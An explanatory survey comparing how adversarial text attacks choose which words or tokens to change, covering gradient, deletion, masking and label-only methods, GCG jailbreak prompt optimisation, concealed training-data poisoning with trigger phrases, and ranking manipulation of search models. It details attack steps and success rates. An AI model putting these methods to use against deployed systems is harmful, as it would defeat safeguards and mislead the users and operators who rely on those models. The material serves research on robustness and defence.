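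In one of the odder examples, a negative review calls "Enigma" a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The attack changes the model's answer by replacing "good" with the stronger praise "terrific", though a reader still sees a complaint about the film.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the scarcity of examples to their strict constraints, which is plausible because TextFooler's success fell sharply under stricter similarity thresholds. But they did not run another search under the same constraints, so the 2% could also reflect poor estimates.

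They also suggest why the character-level model was so much easier to fool. A word-level model looks up each word in a fixed table and maps every string missing from the table to the same unknown token. A character-level model computes a new vector for any string, and a single typo can put that vector close to unrelated words. After "local" became "loral", the nearest words in the model's representation included "moral" and "coral".

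### Estimate first, then test

The pair score depends on a straight-line approximation of the loss, which can be inaccurate. For Liang and colleagues' replacement of "film" with "flim", the approximation predicted less than a sixtieth of the actual rise in the loss. Such errors can affect HotFlip's beam search because it ranks a series of changes by adding up their estimated gains, each computed on the text before that change.

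The common fix is to use the gradient to make a shortlist, run the model on every candidate in it, and keep the one with the best measured loss. This takes one extra forward pass per candidate, but the shortlist may contain only a few dozen of the hundreds of thousands of possible swaps.

How the attacker builds the shortlist affects the choice of position. Suppose the swaps in the example actually raise the loss by 0.5 for "excellent", 0.3 for "really" and 0.02 for "movie". A shortlist of the two highest pair scores contains "really" and "movie", so the attacker picks "really" and misses the best swap. A shortlist of the best substitute at each position contains all three, and the attacker can find with three forward passes that changing "excellent" does the most damage. With this second shortlist, the attacker uses the gradient only to compare substitutes at the same position and uses the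 measured losses to choose between positions.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, plant a few examples in a model's training data so that a chosen phrase later triggers a particular error. To hide the planted examples, they replace every token of the phrase in them with other tokens. The phrase therefore determines which positions must change, and the gradient is used only to find candidate replacements. They warn that the first-order approximation "may be loose", so they take the 50 tokens with the best estimates at a position and compute the attacker's real loss for each. With 50 planted examples, one film title caused a sentiment classifier to label 49% of negative test sentences containing it as positive.

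In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) measured how noisy the gradient estimates are in a related task, searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. For 50 such directions, they drew replacement tokens from the 1,024 with the best estimates and recorded which ones increased the activation. The improvements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, although the largest ones came disproportionately from the top. If the estimates were accurate, the improvements would have clustered there.

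Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even the bottom of that list is in the top half a percent by rating. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary, the better-rated ones did contain more improvements. The gradient is therefore better than chance at separating promising tokens from the rest, but poor at ordering the promising ones, which favours long shortlists. It also underrated some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting marks, and testing can't recover any that the shortlist leaves out.

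### Masking for the position, gradients for the synonym

An attack can also choose the position without gradients. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) mask each word in turn with an unknown-word token whose embedding is all zeros, and select the word whose masking most lowers the probability of the true class. They recompute these scores for the remaining words after every replacement.

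The attack uses gradients when it picks a synonym. The victim's encoder turns the whole text into one vector v, and its final layer assigns v to a class. DeepFool, a method from image attacks, finds the nearest point b on the boundary with another class by repeatedly making a linear approximation of the classifier from its gradients. The attack then runs the encoder on the text with each WordNet synonym and measures how far the text vector moves along the line from v to b. It keeps the synonym that moves the vector furthest towards the boundary, or leaves the word unchanged if every synonym moves the vector away.

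In one positive review, changing "great" to "smashing" lowered the model's probability for the true class from 96.37% to 50.12%. Changing "definitely" to "unquestionably" then lowered it to 15.88% and changed the model's prediction.

Meng and Wattenhofer compared their attack with Probability Weighted Word Saliency (PWWS), which combines masking scores with the measured effect of the best synonym. They tested both attacks on a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM recurrent network (RNN).

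| Dataset and victim | Success rate, PWWS | Success rate, geometry-inspired | Words changed, PWWS | Words changed, geometry-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.95% | 96.12% | 3.59% | 3.19% |
| IMDB, RNN | 84.09% | 99.09% | 3.79% | 2.97% |
| AG News, CNN | 85.95% | 86.49% | 10.01% | 16.33% |
| AG News, RNN | 79.90% | 87.08% | 15.33% | 14.91% |

The geometry-inspired attack succeeds more often than PWWS in all four cases, but its lead is narrow against the CNN on AG News, where it needs many more changes. Meng and Wattenhofer ran PWWS on 1,000 texts from each dataset because it was slow, but ran their own attack on the full test sets.

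The geometry probably explains little of the advantage on IMDB. The classifiers have a single fully connected layer on top of the encoder and IMDB has two classes, so the boundary is flat and a text's distance from it is proportional to the log-odds of the true class. The synonym that moves the text furthest towards the boundary therefore also lowers the true class's probability most, and the basic loop would choose the same one. The figures for the positive review fit this. Its distance from the boundary went from 1.56 to −0.79 and its log-odds went from 3.28 to −1.67, so the log-odds were about 2.1 times the distance at both points.

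The gain on IMDB more likely comes from scoring words repeatedly, since PWWS ranks words only once, at the start. The geometry can make a difference on AG News, which has four classes, because the nearest boundary may belong to any of the three wrong classes.

The gradients in this attack don't save any runs of the model. The encoder still processes the text once for every synonym, and masking adds a run for each remaining word in every round. The average IMDB review is 258 words long after Meng and Wattenhofer's preprocessing, so masking can take more than 250 runs per round before the attack tests any synonyms. HotFlip uses the gradient to avoid this kind of testing.

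### Prompts with nothing to preserve

Many later uses of the pair score have no original wording to preserve. A researcher or attacker adds a short stretch of tokens to a model's input, or writes the whole input from scratch, and can put any token in any of these positions, even if the resulting text makes no sense. The goal is normally to make a particular output more likely, so they search for swaps that lower the loss for that output. The score is the same except that its sign is reversed.

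Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short sequences that cause the same error when placed in front of any input. They start with a repeated filler word such as "the" and average the gradient over a batch of texts. At each position, they use this gradient to shortlist the tokens with the lowest estimated loss, for example 20. They then go through the positions from left to right, regardless of the gradient's size at each one, and keep the sequences with the lowest measured loss on the batch.

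Three added words reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search was not allowed to use words that express sentiment. Testing more candidates per position greatly improved the results. Keeping several sequences in the beam made little or no difference in attacks on classifiers but helped substantially in attacks on a question-answering model. In all the models attacked, scoring the whole vocabulary at a position took less computation than one forward pass.

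Adding more words also strengthened the attack. One word reduced the sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive sentences to 46%, and ten reduced it to 13%. The added words were usually nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), which aims to generate natural-sounding sequences, notes that simple checks can easily detect nonsensical ones.

The same technique can make a model more accurate. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) optimised a few added tokens so that a language model trained to fill in blanks would perform a task without further training. At each search step, they take one added position, shortlist the k tokens with the best gradient estimates (k was between 10 and 100 in their experiments), and run the model once with each to pick one. They shortlist on one batch of data and test on another, which guards against tokens that suit only the first batch.

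This step ranks the tokens for a given position and has no score for comparing positions. On SST sentences, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with the optimised prompt and 85.2% with a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. BERT reached 82.3% with the optimised prompt and 63.2% with the handwritten one. The improvement comes from better tokens in positions that the template had fixed in advance.

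### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, appeared in 2023 as an attack that makes chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. It extends AutoPrompt's search to all positions at once. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and shortlist the tokens with the best estimates at every position of the prompt.
2. Build a batch of candidate prompts, each with one change. For each candidate, draw a position uniformly at random and a token at random from that position's shortlist.
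3. Run the model on the whole batch and continue with the candidate that has the lowest loss.

GCG therefore uses gradients to propose tokens but chooses the position by random sampling and testing. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024), a study of nonsensical prompts, used prompts of 20 tokens, 256 candidates per step and 1,000 steps. With positions drawn uniformly, each position receives about 13 candidates per step on average, and the chance that a step misses a given position is (19/20)^256, or about two in a million.

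At that size, drawing positions at random is practically the same as testing every position. The measured losses are then a better guide than any gradient score to where a change helps most. Ranking the positions could at most change how the search divides its 256 runs among them. Even an implementation that draws a single position for the whole batch would draw each of the 20 positions about 50 times in 1,000 steps.

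A poor choice of position also matters less in GCG than in a word substitution attack. It wastes a forward pass, but GCG has no similarity limit to use up. Unlike the basic loop, GCG can correct an earlier choice.

When Wallace and colleagues restarted their trigger search from different random sequences, the final losses were similar, which they took as a sign that many effective triggers exist. If so, the search can update the positions in many different orders and still reach one of them.

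This argument weakens as the prompt gets longer. With 200 free tokens and the same 256 candidates, each step would leave about 28% of positions untested on average and try only one or two candidates at most of the rest. Some researchers have reported that choosing positions by gradient saves computation in prompt optimisation.

### Evidence from interpretability

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have also used GCG for purposes other than attack, such as feature visualisation, which means constructing an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. This had long been possible for image models, whose pixels can change gradually, but was difficult for text. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extended GCG to search for fairly fluent prompts that activate a neuron or a direction in the model's activations. *ContextBench*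 (2025) provides a standard set of tasks for such methods and notes that GCG alone does not enforce fluency.

A second line of research concerns why nonsensical prompts work. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) showed that an optimised string that people cannot understand often has nearly the same effect on a model as an ordinary prompt. The paper measured similarity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when each continuation is equally likely after either prompt and grows as the model's predictions differ.

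Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, produced such strings with GCG for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters, and for a small model of their own whose tokens are whole words. They then removed one token at a time and measured the KL divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one, a form of deletion score. In a typical prompt, one token had a far larger effect than any other, and most had very little. In one example, the three highest scores were 16.23, 2.75 and 0.74. The most influential token was most often a punctuation mark, usually near the end of the prompt. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern.

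Cherepanova and Zou found far fewer unnecessary tokens. They used GCG to find prompts that make a model reproduce a given text exactly. Removing or replacing a single randomly chosen token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts. If only one token in 20 mattered, a random change would hit it 5% of the time, so many of the tokens must have been necessary. The two results are compatible because exact reproduction is a stricter test. A token that barely shifts the model's predictions overall can still change one word of the output, which is enough to fail.

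Positions in a finished prompt therefore differ in importance, at least by deletion score, but the search should not necessarily have concentrated on the important ones. In an attack on a film review, the attacker wants to make the model's prediction worse, so a word that the model relies on is a good target. In prompt optimisation, a token with a high deletion score already helps the prompt and may have no better replacement. The search needs positions where a swap would improve the prompt, and these may hold tokens that currently have no effect.

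When Cherepanova and Zou added 10 positions to the prompt, lengthening it from 20 to 30 tokens, the success rate on sentences from Wikipedia rose from 40% to 67% for a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2.

However, random choices can make results vary between runs. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly from the same starting prompts on 50 directions in Gemma, most of them difficult. The final activations from one starting prompt typically varied by 0.20 times the highest activation that any text in a large dataset had produced. Starting from fluent text generated by a model led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. In the trigger searches, by contrast, restarts ended at similar losses. A direction that responds to only one or two tokens in the vocabulary has fewer solutions, so an unlucky early choice can leave the search stuck.

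Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts by beam search and keeps them in separate groups so that one prompt with a high early score doesn't displace the rest. It alternates between gradient-based swaps and tokens sampled from the model's predictions. It selects positions either at random or with a bias towards later ones. The bias is there because the method measures the activation at the last token of the prompt. On 486 directions, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG in 70.4% of cases. Cardoso and colleagues did not test the bias separately, so it may have contributed little to this result.

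## Ranking words without the model's gradients

An attacker who can't see a model's weights can still find out how much a word matters by removing it and running the model again. This measures the actual change in the output, whereas a gradient only predicts the effect of a very small change to the input. In its simplest form, the method requires one query for every word in the text.

### Deleting or masking one word at a time

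TextFooler ranks words by their deletion scores. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the victim gives to the true label Y for the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the victim's answer stays the same after the deletion, the score is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the answer changes to another label Z, Jin and colleagues add the probability that Z gains:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

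With two classes, Z gains exactly as much probability as Y loses, so the extra term doubles the score of any word whose deletion changes the answer. This never changes the ranking, because those words already come first. Deleting one of them leaves the true label's probability below 50%, while deleting any other word leaves it above 50%.

With more than two classes, the extra term can change the ranking. Suppose a news classifier gives 0.50 to the true class, World, and 0.30 to Business. Deleting one word lowers World to 0.35 without changing the prediction, so that word scores 0.15. Deleting another word lowers World only to 0.40 but raises Business to 0.45, which changes the prediction to Business. The second word scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and ranks first, although deleting it lowers World's probability by less.

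Ranking a text of n words takes n + 1 queries. TextFooler scores every word before it discards the stop words, so it uses queries on words such as "the" that it will never replace. On IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, the ranking accounts for about 19% of TextFooler's 1,134 queries per text against BERT and about 41% of its 524 queries against a convolutional network. The convolutional network is easier to fool, so the attack tests fewer replacements. A ranking method that uses fewer queries but puts the words in the same order can save at most these shares.

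The masking score replaces the word with an unknown-word token instead of deleting it:

S(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x̂)

Here x̂ is the masked text and y is the true label. Scoring again takes n + 1 queries, but the other words keep their positions. *TSCheater* (2024), an attack on Tibetan models, applies the score to syllables as well as words. BERT-ATTACK, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model, uses a mask token in the same way, as *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) describes.

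In Meng and Wattenhofer's victim models, the unknown-word token has an embedding of zeros, so masking a word replaces its embedding e with zeros. The gradient score −g · e is a first-order estimate of the effect of that change. One backward pass gives this estimate for every word, while masking measures the true effect but needs one query per word.

### Weighting a word by what its synonyms can do

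Deletion and masking scores show how much the victim relies on a word, but they carry no information about whether any substitute would do damage. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, combined the two questions in one score. Their attack, PWWS, works as follows:

1. Mask each word in turn to get its score S.
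2. Run the victim on the text with each WordNet synonym of each word, changing one word at a time. For each word, keep the synonym that lowers the true label's probability most, and call that drop ΔP*.
3. Give each word the score H = softmax(S) · ΔP*. The softmax turns the masking scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing e^S for each word by the sum of e^S over all words.
4. Make the chosen swaps in descending order of H until the label changes.

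The table applies this to the review "The film was truly superb", using invented probabilities. It leaves out the softmax denominator, which is the same for every word and so doesn't affect the order.

| Word | Drop when masked, S | Best synonym | Drop from synonym, ΔP* | e^S × ΔP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.02 | movie | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| truly | 0.05 | really | 0.12 | 0.126 |
| superb | 0.45 | excellent | 0.03 | 0.047 |

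Masking alone would rank "superb" first, but PWWS ranks "truly" first because replacing it with "really" lowers the probability four times as much as replacing "superb" with "excellent". If "excellent" lowered the probability by 0.09 instead of 0.03, the product for "superb" would be 0.141, and its higher masking score would rank it above "truly" even though "really" would still lower the probability more.

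The masking score has limited influence on the product. The probability after masking lies between 0 and 1, so the masking scores of two words in the same text differ by at most 1, and their weights by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. The drops in probability from synonym swaps can differ by a factor of a hundred. PWWS therefore ranks words mostly by their best available swap, and the masking score determines the order of words whose swaps are about equally good.

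ΔP* is the effect of fully replacing a word with one the attacker can use. A gradient norm doesn't measure this effect, because it doesn't depend on which substitutes are available. If a word has no synonyms, as "pie" has none in WordNet, its ΔP* is zero and it drops out of the ranking, even if its gradient is large. HotFlip's pair score also depends on the available substitutes, but it estimates their effect, while PWWS measures it.

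The measurement takes many queries. For a 20-word review with five synonyms per word, PWWS needs 1 + 20 + 100 = 121 queries before it changes anything, whereas TextFooler can start replacing words after 21. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) reports 1,439 queries per successful PWWS attack against BERT on IMDB. PWWS also measures every swap on the original text, so its scores can be out of date after the first swaps.

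### Attackers who see only labels

Deletion scores require the victim model's output probabilities. When the model returns only a label, removing one word rarely changes that label, so nearly every word scores zero. Many label-only attacks therefore don't rank words at the start. They replace words at random until the label changes, then use further queries to undo or improve the replacements. This is slow, and the result depends on the random start.

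Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LimeAttack*, recover a ranking by masking several words at once. They borrow LIME, a method for explaining a model's output by fitting a simple model to its behaviour around one input. For a text of n tokens, LimeAttack creates n variants with randomly chosen words masked, asks the victim for the label of each, and records 1 for the correct label and 0 for a wrong one. It then fits a linear model to these results:

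g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is still visible in the variant and 0 if it is masked. If variants without "superb" usually come back negative and variants with it usually come back positive, "superb" gets a large weight θ. The attack ranks words by these weights.

The ranking takes n queries, about as many as deletion, but each query returns much less information. The linear model has n + 1 unknowns and only n results to fit, so many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and a penalty on complex models determines which set is used. If every variant keeps the correct label, the results can't be used to rank the words. The method is also meant to give more influence to variants close to the original, using the weight exp(−d²/σ²) with σ = 25. If d lies between 0 and 1, as in the published formula, and the code doesn't rescale it, all the weights are between 0.998 and 1,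 so the variants have nearly equal influence.

Even the rough LIME ranking helps. Zhu and colleagues compared it with choosing positions at random, in attacks on BERT limited to 1,000 queries. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words.

| Test set | Success rate, random | Success rate, LIME | Queries, random | Queries, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 30.1% | 39.3% | 157.2 | 153.3 |
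| SST-2 | 32.1% | 36.5% | 148.1 | 132.5 |

The LIME attack used slightly fewer queries overall, even counting those used for ranking, so the ranking saved more queries than it used on these short texts. For a 215-word review, the ranking alone would take more than twice the 100-query limit that Zhu and colleagues set for their main comparison. In that comparison, LimeAttack fooled BERT on 29.2% of Movie Reviews texts, compared with 27.0% for the best of four other label-only attacks.

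Zhu and colleagues also tried LIME where probabilities were available and found no significant advantage over deletion. *OASIS* (2026) continues research on the label-only setting.

### Gradients from a copy of the model

An attacker can also train a copy of the closed model, known as a surrogate, and compute gradients on the copy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PRADA*, did this for the models that search engines use to order documents. Their attacker wants to move a document up the results for some query by swapping words for synonyms, and sees only the order of the results. The attack has four steps:

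1. Send the search model a collection of queries and record the top 100 results for each. Train a BERT model to score the first result above the other 99.
2. On this copy, compute a loss that is high when other documents outscore the target document. Score each token by the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient at its embedding, and keep the top 50 tokens, or 20 for short passages.
3. Shift the embeddings of these tokens in three gradient steps that lower the loss, and pick the synonym of each word that lies closest to its shifted embedding.
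4. Make the swaps one at a time on the real search model, keeping each swap only if the document rises.

Squaring the norm doesn't change the order of the tokens, so step 2 is plain gradient saliency computed on a different model. Once the copy exists, each document needs at most about 50 checks. Scoring by deletion would take more than 1,100 queries for a web page of average length in Wu and colleagues' data, and would produce only changes in rank, many of them zero.

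Using the model's true gradients instead of the copy's raised the success rate only slightly, from 96.7% to 96.8% on full documents and from 91.4% to 94.4% on passages. Any rise in rank, even by one place, counted as a success. When Wu and colleagues chose words at random instead, success fell to 86.1% on documents and 87.1% on passages, which is 10.6 and 4.3 percentage points lower than with the copy's gradients.

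The high success rate with random words shows how much the attack depends on step 4. When Wu and colleagues removed the synonym limit and the check on the real model, and instead used the word nearest to each shifted embedding, the success rate on documents fell to 39.6%.

The copy had an advantage in these tests because it and the search model both started from BERT. With the same copy, the attack still succeeded on 96.1% and 95.7% of documents against two search models with other designs. But Wu and colleagues did not try random words against those two, so the gradients may have contributed less there. Attacks that can use the search model's own gradients can work with very few words. *One Word is Enough* (2026) raises documents in the ranking with a single word about half the time, and lists closed models as future work.

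### Fewer queries than words

In *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, Ghosh and Rusert (2025) search for influential words by repeatedly halving the text. BinarySelect removes each half in turn and continues with the half whose removal lowers the correct label's probability more. It splits that half in the same way until one word is left. In their example, a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for "This movie is definitely the worst I have ever seen!" Removing the first five words lowers this to 0.7, and removing the last five lowers it to 0.4, so the search continues with the last five. Removing "worst I" leaves 0.3 and removing "have ever seen" leaves 0.6, so the search continues with "worst I". Removing "worst" alone leaves 0.2, so the search selects "worst" after six queries instead of ten.

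Each split takes two queries, so finding the first word takes about 2 log₂ n queries. BinarySelect stores the results in a tree and looks for the next word in the most promising part it hasn't fully explored. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, it averaged 17.2 queries to find one word and 57.0 to find ten, compared with 230.6 for testing every word.

However, BinarySelect often misses the word with the highest deletion score. That word was not among its first ten in 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews and 255 of 1,000 AG News texts. A random choice of ten words left it out in 921 and 647, respectively. A search by halves can lose an important word at the first split. If "superb" is in the same half as "boring", removing both may hardly change the probability, so the search goes to the other half.

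Ghosh and Rusert used both methods in an attack that replaces at most 15 words with WordNet synonyms. The table shows the results against BERT, with success rates calculated from their reported accuracies.

| Test set | Queries, word by word | Queries, BinarySelect | Success rate, word by word | Success rate, BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 222 | 150 | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| IMDB | 317 | 173 | 44.4% | 28.5% |
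| AG News | 125 | 127 | 37.1% | 35.3% |

Ghosh and Rusert highlight Yelp, where the attack uses 32% fewer queries and its success rate falls by about 5 percentage points. On IMDB it uses 45% fewer queries, but its success rate falls by more than a third. On the short AG News texts it saves no queries.

The reduction in queries also depends on the 15-word limit. Without a limit, BinarySelect used 526 queries per IMDB review against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, while word-by-word testing used 407. When an attack has to go through most of a text, BinarySelect tests nearly every word as well as the larger pieces, which can almost double the number of queries needed for the ranking. An attacker who knew in advance how many words a text required could choose the better method for it and would need only 341 queries. Ghosh and Rusert tried to predict this from the victim model's confidence,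 but that took at least 419 queries.

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, combine splitting with word-by-word testing. Hybrid Select divides the text into N parts instead of two and keeps dividing the most influential part until it is shorter than a tenth of the text, then tests the remaining words one by one. A variant makes the first cut between sentences, so that no sentence is broken up at that stage. Dynamic Select chooses N from the length of the text, using the values that needed the fewest queries on separate validation texts. The attacks have no limit on the number of words changed, and the query counts cover only successful attacks. On IMDB, the methods compare as follows (N = 3 for both hybrids):

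| Method | DistilBERT: queries (success) | GPT-2: queries (success) | Llama 3: queries (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 425 (99%) | 593 (90%) | 430 (98%) |
| BinarySelect | 484 (98%) | 652 (90%) | 547 (98%) |
| Hybrid | 392 (98%) | 475 (98%) | 427 (100%) |
| Sentence hybrid | 362 (98%) | 443 (98%) | 454 (97%) |
| Dynamic | 456 (98%) | 552 (98%) | 497 (98%) |

Belde and colleagues' headline result is a reduction of about a quarter compared with BinarySelect, from 484 to 362 queries. Word-by-word testing needed 425, so the saving over that older method is 15%, and the sentence hybrid changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. Against Llama 3, the largest of these models, the hybrids saved almost no queries or needed more. On single-sentence film reviews, Hybrid Select reduced the count against DistilBERT from 50 to 38, while the success rate fell by one percentage point. The hybrids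 avoid most of BinarySelect's loss of success, but a gradient ranking takes only about as much computation as three forward passes at any text length, and none of these methods comes near that on a long text.

### Doing the work before the attack

The remaining way to save queries is to learn from other texts beforehand. Enhos and colleagues build a dictionary of substitutions that have fooled a sentiment classifier. For each of 200 frequent words from IMDB reviews, they repeatedly attack 100 reviews containing it and record every swap involved in a successful attack. They score each swap by adding three quantities: how far it lowers the victim's confidence, how often it has changed the label, and a weight from an adapted form of LIME. They then subtract a penalty for changing the meaning, and raise or lower the total as the swap succeeds or fails in later attacks. They keep separate dictionaries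 for swaps that turn positive reviews negative and swaps that do the opposite, because the two sets hardly overlap. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but the reverse swap doesn't reliably make a negative one look positive.

To attack a new review, Enhos and colleagues query the victim model for its label, choose the dictionary for that label and apply the highest-scoring swaps whose words occur in the review. They stop when the label changes or after 30 swaps, then undo any unnecessary swaps. The attack ranks each word by how well its best swap worked in other reviews, without scoring positions in the new text, so a word gets the same priority whatever surrounds it.

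Against BERT on IMDB, the attack succeeded on 98.51% of reviews with an average of 29.11 queries each. After its scores were adjusted through 2,000 further attacks, it succeeded on 99.70% with 27.49 queries, 30% fewer than the 39.26 needed by E2A, an earlier attack that learns which words matter from a separate set of texts. When the swaps came from attacks on a similar model instead of the victim, the attack succeeded on 97.73% of reviews with 31.22 queries.

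None of these counts include building the dictionary, and some of the comparisons look doubtful. Enhos and colleagues report that TextFooler needs 107 queries per success on IMDB, but its deletion ranking alone takes about twice that many on a review of average length. The model they attacked was also trained on only 1,000 reviews, which may have made it easier to fool.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a BERT model to propose the replacements. During training, the model fills randomly chosen masked positions, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the victim's confidence in the true label falls. Because the positions are random, the model learns to propose harmful tokens anywhere in a text, but not which positions to attack. The attack uses the deletion score to choose those. It removes each token in turn, keeps the three positions with the highest scores,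 and tests up to 40 proposed tokens at each.

On SNLI, this attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.03% with an average of 13 queries, compared with 4.00% and 60 queries for TextFooler. The attack changes only the second sentence of each pair. Deleting each of its roughly 8 words to rank them uses most of the 13 queries, so the attack usually succeeds within a few replacements. Ranking the words of a 215-word review the same way would take more than 200 queries.

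The proposed tokens matter more than the training, since an untrained BERT model in the same attack already reduced accuracy to 5.73% with 18 queries. The new token does not have to be a synonym or even a separate word. In one example, the attack changes the victim model's answer by replacing a full stop with the letter "g", so the sentence ends in "those peopleg".

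## Searches that revise their choice of positions

A fixed ranking can be out of date after the first swap, because each replacement changes the context of every other word. Researchers have proposed several searches that correct for this, and they vary widely in how much computation they need.

### When changes interact

Suppose the true class leads every other class by 1.0, and the effect of a change is the amount it takes off that lead. The victim's answer flips once the total effect reaches 1.0. The attacker has one substitute for each of three words, with these effects:

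| Words changed | Total effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.2 |

An attacker who ranks the words by their single effects changes word 1, then word 2, and reaches only 0.7. If the similarity constraint allows no third change, the attack fails. Otherwise it succeeds, but with one more change than necessary. An attacker who rescores the words after changing word 1 finds that word 2 would now add 0.1 and word 3 would add 0.5. Changing word 3 brings the total to 1.1, which flips the answer.

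The two highest-ranked words could be the halves of a phrase such as "top notch". Changing either one breaks the phrase, so changing the other as well adds little. *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse case, in which changing the three highest-ranked words leaves the model's answer correct, while changing only the first and third makes it wrong. The change to the second word undoes part of the effect of the other two.

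Gradients computed on the original text can't represent an interaction, because to first order the effect of two swaps is the sum of their separate effects, g₁ · d₁ + g₂ · d₂. The interaction first appears in the second-order term d₁ᵀHd₂, where H is a table of how fast the gradient at word 2 changes with each number in the embedding of word 1. In the example, the separate effects of words 1 and 2 add up to 1.1 but their combined effect is 0.7, so the interaction is −0.4. For words 1 and 3 it is +0.1. If the attacker runs a new backward pass after swapping word 1, the gradient at word 2 is roughly g₂ + Hᵀd₁, which accounts for the interaction.

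Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *PARSE*, measured how easily a ranking shifts. They ranked the words of 500 texts by masking score, deleted the lowest-ranked word from each text, and ranked the remaining words again. Averaged over three victim models, the rank changed for 45.5% of the words in Movie Reviews sentences and 72.4% of the words in Yelp reviews. Zhan and colleagues call such words unstable and blame this instability for the weak results of fixed rankings.

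The percentages probably overstate the problem. If one word rises from 20th place to 5th, it pushes fifteen others down by one place, and all of them count as unstable. A swap near the bottom also counts as much as one at the top, although an attack may never reach the bottom. Zhan and colleagues themselves found that unstable words come in short runs within the ranking, about 10 words long on Yelp, and concluded that words mostly trade places with others of similar importance.

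### Scoring the words again after each change

The simplest way to revise the choice of positions is to repeat the scoring step of the basic loop after every replacement. With gradients, 20 rounds of scoring take about as much computation as 60 forward passes, whereas masking each remaining word of a 215-word review in turn takes 215 + 214 + … + 196 = 4,110 forward passes over the same number of rounds.

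Recomputing the scores improves only the remaining choices. Suppose that, in the example, changing words 1 and 3 together had an effect of 0.9, while changing words 2 and 3 together had an effect of 1.2. An attacker who changes word 1 first can't reach 1.0 with two changes, however accurate the second-round scores are. Ranking the words again by gradient norm also ignores which substitutes are available.

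Full greedy search measures the effect of each replacement instead of estimating it. In each round, the attacker runs the victim model on every allowed replacement at every position and keeps the best one. This finds words 1 and 3 in the original example. With n words and T substitutes for each, a round takes about n × T queries, or 1,075 for a 215-word review with five substitutes per word.

### Gradient-guided greedy search

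Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, asked when a greedy search is good enough and how gradients could speed it up. They considered a targeted attack and defined f(S) as the highest output for the target class that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The attacker may leave any word in S unchanged, so adding a word to S never lowers f. Finding the best set of m words is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

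A greedy search comes with a guarantee if f is submodular, meaning that a word never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one:

f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y) whenever Y contains X

If this holds for every word w outside Y, a search that always adds the word with the largest measured gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value. The three-word example breaks the condition, because word 3 adds 0.4 on its own but 0.5 after word 1 has changed. The guarantee would be of limited use there anyway, because an attacker needs to cross a threshold and a fixed fraction of the best value may fall short of it. The best pair has an effect of 1.1, and 63% of that is just under 0.70, so the failed attack with an effect of 0.7 would satisfy the guarantee.

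Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two narrow classes of model. The first is a convolutional network without dropout or a softmax layer, whose filters are applied to non-overlapping windows of text. Its output weights must not be negative, and no replacement may lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, with positive weights and a non-decreasing concave activation function. The LSTM in their experiments has 512 hidden units, so neither result covers it, and neither applies to transformers.

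Their attack doesn't measure every gain. It selects positions by gradient norm:

1. Compute the gradient of the target class's output at every word's embedding, and take the five words with the largest L2 norms.
2. Run the victim on every combination of substitutes for these five words, including combinations that leave some of them unchanged.
3. Keep the best combination. Return to step 1 unless the target class has passed a probability of 0.7 or the attack has reached its limit on changed words.

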